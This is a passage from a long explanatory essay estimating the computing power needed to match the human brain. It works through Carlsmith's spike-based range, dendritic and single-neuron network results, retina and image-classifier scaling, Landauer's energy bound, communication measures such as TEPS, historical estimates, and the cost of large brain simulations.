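Carlsmith regards the Izhikevich model as a reasonable default and thinks the Hodgkin–Huxley model is more detailed than it needs to be to reproduce the brain's abilities. Simpler models have had some success at predicting when real neurons fire. One that he lists predicted about 60 per cent of the spikes of one kind of cortical neuron and 82 per cent of another's. But these tests injected current into the cell body of a neuron in a dish, bypassing the branches that normally receive its input. It's also unclear how accurate the predictions have to be, because a model could predict most of a neuron's spikes and miss the few that matter, and for most of the brain nobody knows which spikes matter.

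The simulation would need less compute if it did not have to check at every tick. Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisors, suggested that a program could collect a neuron's inputs over some period and then work out all its spikes for that period at once.

### Learning

The estimate so far treats synaptic weights as fixed. A brain also changes its synapses while it works, and Carlsmith includes compute for this because learning a new task is one of the things a brain can do. This compute is part of the running compute, and it covers learning as it happens but not all the earlier experience that produced an adult brain.

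Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per spike arriving at a synapse, and thinks the true number may be less than one. A Hebbian learning rule takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP each time it changes a synapse. Learning by something like back-propagation would roughly double the compute needed to run the network, since the error signals travel back through the same connections. In a model by Benna and Fusi, each synapse has several interacting variables that change at different speeds, so that new learning is less likely to wipe out old memories. Carlsmith estimates, very tentatively, that this takes 2 to 30 times as much compute as a model with one number per synapse.

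Many of the changes are also slow. In adult mice, only 3 to 5 per cent of the tiny spines on which many synapses sit appeared or disappeared over two weeks. Even a calculation that takes many operations adds little to the operations per second if the program seldom has to do it. But a synapse may need to store and update a lot of information between visible changes, and some forms of learning depend on the timing of spikes to within a few milliseconds. Konrad Kording, another of the neuroscientists Carlsmith consulted, suggested that the brain may also tune its ion channels, which far outnumber its synapses. Carlsmith counts learning among the largest uncertainties in the method.

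The estimates for synapses, firing decisions and learning add up to $3 \times 10^{13}$ to $3 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP/s. Carlsmith keeps the range at $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ because the inputs are too rough for a factor of three to matter.

### Where the range comes from

The synapse estimate spans a factor of 10,000. The number of synapses contributes a factor of ten, the firing rate another ten, and the FLOP per spike a hundred. So half of the range, in orders of magnitude, comes from the FLOP per spike, which microscopes and electrodes can't measure because it depends on which details of a synapse matter for thinking. In the estimate for firing decisions, the entire range comes from the choice of model. Better measurements of the brain would therefore narrow these estimates less than one might hope.

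There is also an assumption that the range leaves out altogether. Carlsmith charges nothing for a synapse at which no spike arrives. Some brain simulations instead update every synapse at every tick. With a tick of one millisecond and one FLOP per update, the cost is

$$10^{14} \times 1{,}000 \times 1 = 10^{17} \text{ FLOP/s}$$

for the lower synapse count and $10^{18}$ for the higher one, before any allowance for complications. Ordinary artificial networks are in a similar position, since they usually carry out the multiplication even when a unit's output is zero. A network with $10^{14}$ weights that updated 100 times a second would use $2 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP/s, two thousand times Carlsmith's low figure for the same number of connections.

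Counting an operation only when a synapse receives a spike seems right for estimating how much work the brain does, because in the simple model a synapse without a spike contributes nothing. But that count may be far too low for deciding what computer to buy.

### Computation inside dendrites

The main argument for higher estimates concerns dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives most of its synaptic inputs. Inputs that arrive close together on one branch can have a much larger effect than the same inputs spread over the cell, and a branch can produce its own local spikes. The simple models omit these effects and treat dendrites as wires that carry every input to the cell body, where the neuron adds them up.

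In 2020 Albert Gidon and colleagues reported an unusual kind of spike in the dendrites of human neurons. They injected current into dendrites in slices of living cortex that surgeons had removed from patients. In some dendrites, this produced a spike that was largest when the current was just strong enough to trigger it and shrank as the current increased. In a computer model, these spikes let a single dendritic branch respond to either of two inputs but not to both together.

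No PDP unit with a simple threshold can do that. To fire for either input alone, each weight must exceed the threshold, and the threshold must be positive, or the unit would fire with no input. The two weights together then exceed the threshold by even more, so the unit also fires for both inputs. The calculation requires a small network of units.

The finding counts against equating a neuron with a single unit, but it has little effect on estimates of the brain's compute. Two hidden units and one output unit can solve the problem with six weights instead of two, which roughly triples the arithmetic. That increase is small for estimates that are uncertain by a factor of 10,000.

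A much larger number comes from an attempt to measure the complexity of a whole neuron. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) asked how big an artificial network must be to imitate one neuron. They fed random patterns of input spikes to a detailed simulation of a neuron, then trained networks to predict its output from the same inputs, one millisecond at a time.

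The first test used a very simple simulated neuron, which adds up its inputs, lets the total leak away over time, and fires at a threshold. A network with a single hidden unit learned to imitate it almost perfectly. The second test used a large pyramidal neuron from the fifth layer of a rat's cortex, simulated with its full branching shape and the electrical properties of its dendrites. Networks in which every unit connected to every unit of the next layer did not fit it well. A temporally convolutional network, which applies the same sets of weights at each successive moment of the input, succeeded with seven layers of 128 channels (roughly, units) each.

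This network accounted for 94.6 per cent of the variation in the voltage at the cell body. Its spike predictions scored 0.9911 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. This means that, given one millisecond in which the cell fired and one in which it didn't, the network would rate the first as more likely to contain a spike about 99 times in 100. The fit is good, but further from perfect than the score suggests. A cell that fires once a second is silent for 999 of every 1,000 milliseconds, so if the network wrongly predicted a spike in 1 per cent of those, it would predict about ten false spikes for every real one.

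Most of the complexity came from NMDA receptors, molecules at synapses whose effect depends on the local voltage and therefore on what neighbouring synapses are doing. When the researchers removed these receptors from the simulation, one hidden layer was enough. The journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives a range of five to eight layers for the full neuron and reports that the network also worked on inputs very different from its training data.

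ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, a summary from the researchers' own institute, puts the result at 600 to 900 artificial units per neuron. The arithmetic is worse than that suggests, because each unit reads many inputs at many moments. Carlsmith worked it out. The simulated neuron had 1,278 synaptic inputs. On his count the bottom layer, which reads all of them over 35 time steps into 128 channels, takes

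$$1{,}278 \times 35 \times 128 \approx 5.7 \text{ million}$$

multiplications, each followed by an addition. The other six layers take

$$6 \times 128 \times 35 \times 128 \approx 3.4 \text{ million}$$

more. The network does all this every millisecond, which comes to about 9 billion multiplications and as many additions per second, or roughly $2 \times 10^{10}$ FLOP/s for one neuron. If each of $10^{11}$ neurons cost that much, the brain would need

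$$10^{11} \times 2 \times 10^{10} = 2 \times 10^{21} \text{ FLOP/s}$$

or 20,000 times the top of Carlsmith's range.

It would also undermine the hundred-step argument, which depends on each step being simple. At $2 \times 10^{10}$ FLOP/s, a neuron would perform 100 million operations in each five-millisecond step.

However, multiplying by all the brain's neurons gives too high an estimate. Most of them are granule cells in the cerebellum, which have about five inputs each and cannot plausibly need a network built for 1,278 inputs. Counting only the 16 billion neurons of the cortex gives $3 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP/s, which is still 3,000 times the top of the range.

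Human neurons may be harder to imitate than rat neurons. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, from 2025, compares simulated neurons from the upper layers of the cortex in both species. Networks with 128 units per layer predicted the human neuron's spikes less accurately than the rat neuron's at every depth tried. The paper attributes this to human neurons' larger and more elaborate dendrites and the behaviour of their NMDA receptors. The difference in accuracy can't be converted into FLOP, but it gives no reason to think that the rat figure is too high for humans.

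### Why copying a neuron may cost more than replacing it

The network had to reproduce everything the simulated neuron did, to the millisecond, in response to random input. A brain may rely on only a small part of this behaviour. If the next neuron is affected mainly by roughly how many spikes arrive in a tenth of a second, most of the network's computation went into detail the brain doesn't use. ELSC leaves the question of which of a neuron's capabilities the brain uses to future work.

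Carlsmith shows how large such an excess can be with the V100, a computer chip of the time. It has about $2 \times 10^{10}$ transistors, and its clock ticks about $10^9$ times a second. Someone who did not know how the chip worked might assume one FLOP per transistor per tick and conclude that matching it takes $2 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP/s. The chip actually performs about $10^{14}$ FLOP/s, so the estimate is 200,000 times too high. The gap arises because each useful operation requires a great many transistor switches. If the deep-network figure for the brain were too high by the same factor, the answer would be $10^{16}$ FLOP/s, well inside Carlsmith's range, but there is no particular reason to expect the same factor for neurons.

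A smaller network might also do the same job. The researchers described their network's size as an upper limit, since training can fail to find the smallest network that works. A slightly worse fit may also need much less computation. Carlsmith lists a 2018 model by Ujfalussy and colleagues that predicted a simulated neuron's voltage with over 90 per cent accuracy, using a single non-linear step for all the dendrites. The two studies used different cells and inputs, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the last few per cent of accuracy may require much of the computation.

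Dario Amodei, then a technical advisor to Open Philanthropy, argued more generally that dendrites should add only modestly to the compute required, because they form a tree. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 synapses, an addition takes 1 FLOP and a non-linear step takes 10. Summing all the inputs at the cell body then takes 1,010 FLOP. If the synapses instead sit on ten branches, each summing 100 inputs and applying its own non-linear step, the branches take 1,100 FLOP and the cell body another 20. The total of 1,120 FLOP is 11 per cent higher, and the neuron can do more interesting things. A tree cannot have more branching points than inputs, so even in the extreme case the arithmetic increases only about elevenfold.

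However, this compares the two neurons at a single tick. Carlsmith's synapse estimate counts only spikes, so a neuron with 1,000 synapses and one spike per synapse per second needs 1,000 FLOP/s. Computing ten branches every millisecond, at 10 FLOP per branch, takes $10 \times 10 \times 1{,}000 = 100{,}000$ FLOP/s, a hundred times as much. This is less than a tenth of the top of his range for a neuron. With a hundred branches, the total would be about equal to that upper figure. His range can therefore accommodate dendrites that compute, provided that each does something fairly simple.

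Neither side can cite an experiment that settles the question. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed training a single living pyramidal neuron to do something that normally takes a deep network, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be very strong evidence that the simple models are inadequate, but Christiano was very sceptical that it would work. Carlsmith points out that needing a large network to predict a neuron doesn't make the neuron as capable as the network, just as a hurricane can't do everything that the supercomputer forecasting it can. He treats the result as suggestive and doesn't change his range, which seems fair for a study of one simulated cell type. The study is still the best reason to think the range could be far too low.

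### Glia and slow chemical signals

Glial cells do more than keep neurons alive. In zebrafish, glial cells called astrocytes build up a record of failed attempts at an action and then cause the fish to change its behaviour. Some astrocytes respond to nearby neurons within a few hundred milliseconds. Neurons also release chemicals that spread through the surrounding tissue and change how whole circuits respond, as when a strange noise at night makes someone alert.

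Carlsmith accepts that these processes matter and asks whether modelling them would add much to the compute required. There are about as many glial cells as neurons, so if each took as much compute to model as a neuron, the total would at most double. One estimate is that a non-neuronal cell uses only 3 per cent as much energy as a neuron, which suggests that such cells don't do most of the computing. The slow chemical signals seem to need even less compute, because they act on many cells at once and a neuron may have to fire about 400 times to release a single packet of one of these chemicals.

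However, a single human astrocyte may influence some two million synapses, so counting cells could understate what astrocytes do. Simulating how a chemical spreads through tissue can also take a lot of compute, even if the chemical's effect on behaviour is simple. Carlsmith's best guess is that none of this changes the range, which he says is based partly on his sense that neuroscientists treat these mechanisms as secondary.

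### Enough and required

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that $10^{15}$ FLOP/s is enough to match what the human brain can do with the right software, which could be very hard to write. He puts the probability that more than $10^{21}$ FLOP/s is required below 10 per cent. These probabilities are his own judgements after weighing all his methods, and he warns that the experts willing to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures.

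The $10^{15}$ FLOP/s figure is an estimate of how much compute would be enough to match the brain. People often shorten this to "the brain runs at $10^{15}$ FLOP/s", which is a different claim. Carlsmith explains the difference with the example of someone who wants to build a brick bridge across a river where the only existing bridge is steel. By working out how many bricks would do the job of that much steel, they might become confident that 100,000 bricks are enough. But a better design might need half as many, so they wouldn't know that 100,000 are required. Nor would it make much sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge "really" contains.

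If a model of the brain's synapses and neurons can match the brain's abilities at $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, then that much compute is enough, but a program that works differently might need far less. For example, a person multiplying two long numbers uses billions of neurons for minutes, while a pocket calculator does it with a few thousand simple operations. Studying the brain cannot show that $10^{15}$ FLOP/s is required, because that would mean ruling out every program that needs less.

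Patterns in the brain's activity suggest that less compute might be enough. Carlsmith cites evidence that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons varies in only about ten independent ways. Some of this duplication may exist because single neurons are unreliable, a problem computers don't have. If a program could track ten quantities instead of thousands of neurons, it would need far less compute. Carlsmith finds the arguments for figures below his range more convincing than those for figures above it, but he notes that it's generally easier to show that something is enough than that it is required.

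Christiano expected that, for at least some tasks, the compute that is enough would be close to the compute required. He thought the brain probably does some tasks about as efficiently as possible while using most of its resources. For those tasks, a good estimate of what the brain does would also be a good estimate of what a machine needs. Carlsmith did not investigate this, and it is hard to see how anyone could identify such a task without knowing much more about how the brain does it.

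The estimate also assumes that the machine has all the memory it needs and can move data as fast as its processors can use it. On real computers, this is often harder to achieve than the processing speed itself. The machine also needs the right software. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986. Even at a million FLOP/s per neuron, simulating them would take only $3 \times 10^8$ FLOP/s, which an ordinary laptop can supply. But when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations.

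## Estimates from the retina, energy use and communication

The least certain number in the synapse estimate is the amount of arithmetic each arriving spike requires, which Carlsmith could only place between 1 and 100 FLOP. Several researchers have tried to avoid relying on it by starting from a part of the nervous system whose job a computer can already do, from the energy the brain uses, or from the rate at which signals move within it.

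### Scaling up the retina

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, spent years writing programs that let robots see. The retina does some of the same work. Besides the cells that detect light, it has a thin layer of circuitry that picks out edges and movement before anything reaches the brain. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, worked out how much computing would do that job. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, each reporting on one patch of the image about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement in a patch, so matching the retina takes

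$$10^6 \times 10 \times 100 = 10^9 \text{ instructions per second}$$

or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). Moravec put the brain at about 100,000 times the size of the retina, which gives $10^{14}$ instructions per second for the whole brain. In a later text, which Foresight Institute's *early retirement how soon* quotes, he used a factor of 75,000, the ratio of a 1,500-gram brain to 0.02 grams of retinal circuitry. That comes to $7.5 \times 10^{13}$, and he rounded it to the same $10^{14}$.

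The estimate depends on what one scales by. *Robot Predictions Evolution* describes a similar calculation that Moravec had made in the mid-1980s. It started from the same $10^9$ operations per second for the retina but scaled up by the number of neurons, which gave $10^{13}$ for the brain. Neither choice is obviously right. Scaling by synapses might well give a higher figure than either, since a typical cortical neuron has thousands of synapses and most retinal neurons have far fewer.

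An instruction is also not quite a FLOP. Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, a project that studies how AI might develop, converted Moravec's figure and found that running a brain would cost about $3 an hour. At her price of $10^{-13}$ dollars for one FLOP/s sustained for an hour, that implies $3 \times 10^{13}$ FLOP/s, about a third of Moravec's figure in instructions per second. The difference hardly matters for estimates this rough.

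In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had special chips that made it equivalent to an ordinary computer running at about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to a task as unnatural as chess, so the near-equal match seemed to support the estimate.

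But nobody had measured the one-thirtieth figure for Kasparov, and a different guess would have supported a different estimate. The check also depends on how efficient the chess program is. Programs running on mobile phones have since played better than Deep Blue with far less computing, so repeating Moravec's check with one of them would give a much lower estimate of the brain's computing power.

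The retina calculation has the same weakness, because the figure of 100 instructions per detection describes Moravec's programs rather than the retina. The programs also detect only edges and movement, while the retina does other things, such as adjusting to changes in brightness. Carlsmith notes that some estimates based on recent deep-network models of retinal neurons are higher. These models are built to reproduce the signals that retinal cells send, whereas Moravec wanted only a program that did something equally useful. As with single neurons, copying the tissue seems to require more computation than replacing it with a program that is equally useful.

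Even an exact figure for the retina's computation would be hard to scale up to the whole brain, because the retina is unusual tissue. Most of its neurons signal with smoothly varying voltages instead of spikes, and it doesn't learn new skills the way the cortex does. If learning takes a lot of computation, scaling up the retina's figure by mass will give a poor estimate for the cortex.

### Scaling up an image classifier

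Carlsmith calls this kind of estimate the functional method. His other version compares the visual cortex, which processes what the eyes see, with artificial networks that label photographs. By 2020 such networks could sort photographs into a thousand categories about as accurately as people. They were also among the best models for predicting the activity of neurons in the visual cortex, which suggests that the resemblance extends a little beyond accuracy.

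One of these networks, ResNet-152, uses about $10^{10}$ FLOP to classify an image. At ten images a second, it would need $10^{11}$ FLOP/s. To turn that into a figure for the brain, one has to decide what share of the brain's work the network does:

| Share of the brain's work | Implied total for the brain |
|---|---|
| One hundredth | $10^{13}$ FLOP/s |
| One ten-thousandth | $10^{15}$ FLOP/s |
| One millionth | $10^{17}$ FLOP/s |

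The first and last rows are the two ends of the range Carlsmith reached by counting spikes, so the functional method can produce any figure in that range. Nobody knows which share is right. The visual cortex also judges distance, follows moving objects and helps guide the hands, and neuroscientists disagree about what else it does. A network that matches people on a labelled set of photographs may still be worse than they are at recognising objects in poor light or from odd angles. Carlsmith gives the functional method less weight for these reasons.

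He does take the comparison as weak evidence that his range isn't much too low. A millionth of the cortex is about 16,000 neurons, roughly the number in the cubic-millimetre H01 sample. If the brain needed $10^{19}$ FLOP/s, the classifier would use only as much compute as about 160 cortical neurons, and it is hard to believe that so few could tell a thousand kinds of object apart.

### Landauer's bound

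A human brain uses about 20 watts, roughly a fifth of what the body uses at rest. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information requires a minimum amount of energy. If that is right, 20 watts limits how much information the brain can erase each second, which may set an upper bound on the computing a machine would need to match the brain. Carlsmith calls this the limit method.

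To see where the minimum comes from, suppose that a box contains a single gas molecule, and that its position stores one bit: the left half of the box means 0 and the right half means 1. Erasing the bit means getting the molecule into the left half, whichever half it started in. A piston that slides from the right-hand wall to the middle will do it. The molecule keeps hitting the piston, so pushing takes work. At temperature $T$, one molecule in a volume $v$ exerts a pressure of $kT/v$, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, $1.38 \times 10^{-23}$ joules per degree. If the piston moves as slowly and efficiently as possible, squeezing the box from volume $V$ to $V/2$ takes

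$$W = \int_{V/2}^{V} \frac{kT}{v}\, dv = kT \ln 2$$

and this energy escapes as heat. Landauer's claim is that no cleverer device can do better. Erasure turns two possible states into one, and the second law of thermodynamics requires the surroundings to gain at least as much disorder as the box loses.

Body temperature is about 310 degrees above absolute zero, which makes the minimum about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules per bit. A brain that spent all its energy on erasing bits could therefore erase at most

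$$\frac{20}{3 \times 10^{-21}} \approx 7 \times 10^{21} \text{ bits per second}$$

This is a limit on bit erasures. Converting it to a limit of $7 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP/s requires assuming that each step of the brain's computation erases at least one bit, and that one FLOP is enough for a machine to do the work of one such step.

A computation can in principle avoid erasing information if it keeps enough at every step to run backwards. A brain that worked this way could take any number of steps without reaching Landauer's limit. Real neurons don't seem to work this way, because a neuron adds up thousands of inputs and either fires or stays silent. An enormous number of different input combinations produce the same output, so the inputs can't be recovered from it.

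We can be less sure that one FLOP per step is enough. The planets lose almost no energy as they orbit the sun, but a computer needs many operations to predict their positions. The brain might likewise depend on a physical process that uses almost no energy but takes a lot of arithmetic to simulate. This would matter only if a digital machine couldn't get the same result with less arithmetic in some other way, and no one has identified a process in the brain for which that is true.

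There is also some doubt about the formula. David Wolpert, of the Santa Fe Institute, told Carlsmith that Landauer's original version applies to a simple case, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 23, 2020* (2020). In the example of the box, the molecule was equally likely to be in either half. But if a neuron fires once a second and is recorded every millisecond, the record contains 999 zeros for every 1. Each of those digits carries only about 0.011 bits of information, so the minimum energy needed to erase it is nearly 90 times lower.

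Other considerations lower the limit. *Brain Efficiency*, a long forum post, argues that $kT \ln 2$ understates the minimum energy needed, because a system that stores a bit must also protect it from noise with an energy barrier. Random heat flips a bit across a barrier of height $E$ with a probability of roughly $e^{-E/kT}$. Keeping errors to one in a trillion takes a barrier of about $28kT$, or 40 times Landauer's figure. If every erasure lost that much energy, the brain could erase fewer than $2 \times 10^{20}$ bits a second. The brain also can't spend all of its 20 watts on erasing bits, since it has to keep its cells alive and send signals over long distances.

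Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that matching the brain requires more compute than the limit method's upper bound, though he doesn't consider the method conclusive. Several experts he consulted were quite confident in arguments of this kind, but others were not. Some of these arguments don't rely directly on Landauer's principle.

The bound is so far above most other estimates that it rules out very little, but it is relevant to the figure of $2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP/s that came from imitating a single neuron with a deep network. At that rate, the brain's 20 watts would allow $10^{-20}$ joules per operation, only about three times Landauer's minimum. If the brain carried out all those operations and each one erased a bit, it would have to be close to the most efficient computer that physics permits. It seems much more likely that most of the network's arithmetic corresponds to nothing the brain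 computes.

### What a signal costs the brain

A lower and perhaps more useful estimate comes from dividing the brain's power by the energy that a real signal uses. Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, looked at how signals travel along axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's output. Many axons have an insulating sheath with small gaps, called nodes of Ranvier, and the signal in effect jumps from one gap to the next. Merkle took the cost of a jump to be $5 \times 10^{-15}$ joules and the energy available for signalling to be 10 watts:

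$$\frac{10}{5 \times 10^{-15}} = 2 \times 10^{15} \text{ jumps per second}$$

*Energetics of the brain and AI* reports that he judged this to be about equal to the number of operations at synapses and estimated a final range of $10^{13}$ to $10^{16}$ operations per second.

One jump uses over a million times Landauer's minimum energy, which accounts for nearly all of the gap between Merkle's figure and $7 \times 10^{21}$. His method doesn't require a synapse count or a firing rate. But it depends on how many jumps each synaptic operation involves, and it leaves open how many FLOP a machine would need to perform one such operation, so it doesn't fully avoid the problem he wanted to get around.

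### Moving data around

Large computers often spend more time fetching numbers than doing arithmetic with them. *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* (Grace, 2015) suggests that communication could be a bottleneck for brains too. If so, FLOP/s is the wrong measure for comparing brains with computers.

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* measures the brain in traversed edges per second (TEPS), a unit taken from a computer test. In the test, a computer explores a huge graph, which is a set of points joined by lines called edges. It starts at one point, finds that point's neighbours, then finds their neighbours, and so on until it has reached every point it can. The score is the number of edges it follows each second, and the test involves little arithmetic. For the brain, AI Impacts treats neurons as the points and synapses as the edges, and counts one traversal each time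 a spike arrives at a synapse. With 1.8 to $3.2 \times 10^{14}$ synapses and 0.1 to 2 spikes per second per neuron, this gives the brain between $0.18 \times 10^{14}$ and $6.4 \times 10^{14}$ TEPS.

The TEPS estimate uses the first two factors of Carlsmith's synapse estimate but leaves out the FLOP per spike, so its range spans a factor of only 36 instead of 10,000. It adds no new information about the brain, but it greatly changes the computer's side of the comparison. AI Impacts estimated that matching the brain's TEPS would cost between $4,700 and $170,000 an hour at the prices of the time. In the same year, Grace estimated a cost of $3 an hour for matching Moravec's figure in FLOP/s.

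A single V100 chip performs $10^{14}$ FLOP/s, which matches Moravec's estimate for the brain, but it falls short on memory and reading speed. The larger version has 32 gigabytes of memory and can read about 900 gigabytes a second. If each synapse needs one byte, $1.8 \times 10^{14}$ synapses would fill more than 5,000 of these chips. Reading one byte for each arriving spike would take the full reading speed of between 20 and about 700 of them. Carlsmith reports a remark by Adam Marblestone, a technical advisor to Open Philanthropy, that a brain stores its long-term memories in the same place as it computes, while a conventional computer has to move data back and forth.

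TEPS may exaggerate the problem, however. The test uses a graph in which the next edge could lead almost anywhere, so the computer can't fetch data in advance. A computer running an artificial network arranged in layers uses the weights in a fixed order and can read them in large blocks, which is much faster. It can also use each weight for many inputs at once before fetching the next. A machine that matched the brain's abilities with such a network could do so with a lower TEPS score than the brain's. Carlsmith says he hasn't vetted communication estimates and mentions them mainly to encourage further work.

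Interest in machines built around communication goes back to the time of the PDP volumes. In a 1985 book, W. Daniel Hillis described the Connection Machine, a computer he designed with tens of thousands of very simple processors and a network for passing messages between them. Terrence Sejnowski, who had written a chapter of the PDP volumes with Hinton, reviewed the book in *Computing with Connections* (1987), where he plotted the growing computing power of supercomputers against an estimate for the human brain.

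In a later article, *Computation in the Age of Neuroscience*, Sejnowski and Churchland (1993) put the brain of a honeybee at about 10 teraflops, or $10^{13}$ FLOP/s, and called this estimate rough and conservative. The most powerful computers of the day were approaching a thousandth of that. A bee has about a million neurons, so the estimate works out to about $10^7$ FLOP/s per neuron. At the same rate, a human brain with 86 billion neurons would need nearly $10^{18}$ FLOP/s. Moravec's figure for the human brain is much lower, equal to only ten bee brains on this estimate.

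### Why the estimates differ

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, published another well-known estimate in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection to get $2 \times 10^{16}$ calculations per second. The online list *Computer performance by orders of magnitude* includes a 2001 estimate of $3.68 \times 10^{16}$ for simulating a human brain in real time.

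| Author | Year | Method | Value for the human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | mid-1980s | Retina, scaled by neurons | $10^{13}$ operations/s |
| Merkle | 1989 | Energy per signal | $10^{13}$ to $10^{16}$ operations/s |
| Sejnowski and Churchland | 1993 | Bee brain, here scaled by neurons | about $10^{18}$ FLOP/s |
| Moravec | 1998 | Retina, scaled by size | $10^{14}$ instructions/s |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | Connections × calculations per second | $2 \times 10^{16}$ calculations/s |
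| AI Impacts | 2015 | Communication | $0.18$ to $6.4 \times 10^{14}$ TEPS |
| Carlsmith | 2020 | Spikes arriving at synapses | $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ FLOP/s |
| Carlsmith | 2020 | Landauer's bound | at most $7 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP/s |

The last row is an upper limit, so it doesn't conflict with the other estimates. Much of the spread among those estimates comes from a few choices. Kurzweil's 200 calculations per second is 200 to 2,000 times the average firing rate that Carlsmith uses. With Carlsmith's rate, Kurzweil's method would give $10^{13}$ to $10^{14}$, no more than Moravec's figure. The two retina estimates differ only in whether Moravec scaled by number of neurons or by size.

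Moravec and Merkle also estimated different quantities, in different units. Moravec estimated how much computation a well-written program would need to do the brain's job, while Merkle estimated how many signals the brain sends. The two figures could differ by a large factor in either direction even if both were correct.

Several of the figures fall between $10^{14}$ and $10^{16}$, but this is limited evidence that the answer lies there, because the estimates are not all independent. Kurzweil, AI Impacts and Carlsmith all multiply a similar number of synapses by a rate, so their results agree partly because their synapse counts do. Moravec's and Merkle's estimates depend less on that count. However, Moravec's depends on how efficient robot vision programs were in the 1990s, and Merkle's spans a factor of a thousand, so other estimates can easily overlap with it.

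## What large brain simulations cost and what they achieve

Several research groups have used supercomputers to simulate networks with as many neurons as a brain, or a large part of one. These simulations show how much computing power such networks need in practice, and whether a network of that size does anything intelligent.

### Point neurons and branching neurons

Most large simulations use point neurons, which have no shape. A point neuron adds up its inputs in one place and fires when the total is high enough. In the most common version, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, the total also drains away over time. Let $v_i(t)$ be the voltage of neuron $i$ above its resting level. For each time step of length $\Delta t$, the program computes

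$$v_i(t+\Delta t) = e^{-\Delta t/\tau}\, v_i(t) + \sum_j w_{ij}\, s_j(t)$$

Here $s_j(t)$ is 1 if a spike from neuron $j$ arrives during the step and 0 if not, $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the synapse, and $\tau$ sets how fast the voltage leaks. If $v_i$ reaches a threshold, the neuron sends a spike and its voltage returns to zero. This model neuron is similar to a PDP unit, except that it keeps a fading trace of earlier input and sends spikes instead of numbers.

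Suppose $\tau$ is 10 milliseconds, the threshold is 15 millivolts and each arriving spike adds 1 millivolt. Ten spikes arrive together and raise the voltage to 10 millivolts. If seven more arrive one millisecond later, the voltage reaches $0.905 \times 10 + 7 = 16.05$, and the neuron fires. If those seven arrive ten milliseconds later, most of the first voltage has leaked away, so the voltage reaches only $0.368 \times 10 + 7 = 10.7$ and the neuron does not fire.

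Updating a simulated neuron takes about three operations: one multiplication for the leak, one addition for the input and one comparison with the threshold. This comes to 3,000 FLOP/s per neuron with a time step of 1 millisecond, and 30,000 with a step of 0.1 milliseconds. Each arriving spike requires one more addition, regardless of the step length. A neuron with 10,000 synapses that each receive one spike a second therefore needs 13,000 FLOP/s with the longer step and 40,000 with the shorter one.

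Longer time steps require less computation but make a simulation less accurate. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) compared steps of 1 millisecond with steps of 1 microsecond. After one simulated second the voltages differed by about 5 per cent, and the error tended to grow in longer runs.

The more detailed kind of model divides each neuron into compartments, short pieces of its branches that each have their own voltage. For compartment $k$,

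$$C\,\frac{dV_k}{dt} = I_k^{syn} - I_k^{ion} + \sum_l g_{kl}\,(V_l - V_k)$$

where $C$ is the compartment's capacity to store charge, $I_k^{syn}$ is the current from its synapses, $I_k^{ion}$ is the current that leaves through its membrane, and the sum is the current from neighbouring compartments, which flows faster when the link $g_{kl}$ is stronger. Such a model can reproduce the local effects in dendrites that a point neuron leaves out. If each compartment costs as much as a Hodgkin–Huxley neuron, 1.2 million FLOP/s, a neuron with 100 of them costs 120 million. That is 3,000 times the cost of the point neuron with the shorter step.

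### The largest runs

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Seconds of computing per second of brain activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K computer, 2013 | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | 82,944 processors | 2,400 |
| Digital Brain, 2022 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | 65 to 119 |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, 2025 | 9 million, with compartments | 26 billion | 145,728 nodes | about 32 |
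| Macaque visual areas, 2025 | 4.1 million | 24 billion | 32 GPUs | about 15 |
| CerebroSim, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 18,432 nodes | not reported |

A GPU is a chip that does many calculations at once, and a node is one of the computers that make up a supercomputer. All the runs except the one on Fugaku used point neurons.

RIKEN (2013), the Japanese institute that housed the K computer, reported that its simulation took 40 minutes to reproduce one second of activity in a network with about 2 per cent of the brain's neurons. Nine years later, Lu and colleagues simulated as many neurons as the brain has, with a slowdown about 20 to 40 times smaller. But their simulated cortical neurons had an average of 1,000 synapses each, while the H01 sample suggests that real ones have more than 9,000.

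The mouse simulation went for detail. A Japanese and American team modelled the whole cortex of a mouse, and the Allen Institute, one of the partners, describes how the model follows ions and voltages through the many compartments of each neuron. The slowdown of about 32 comes from a blog post, *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025). Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, give the run's estimated computing rate as $7.31 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP/s. If both figures are right, each neuron took

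$$\frac{7.31 \times 10^{15} \times 32}{9 \times 10^{6}} \approx 2.6 \times 10^{10}$$

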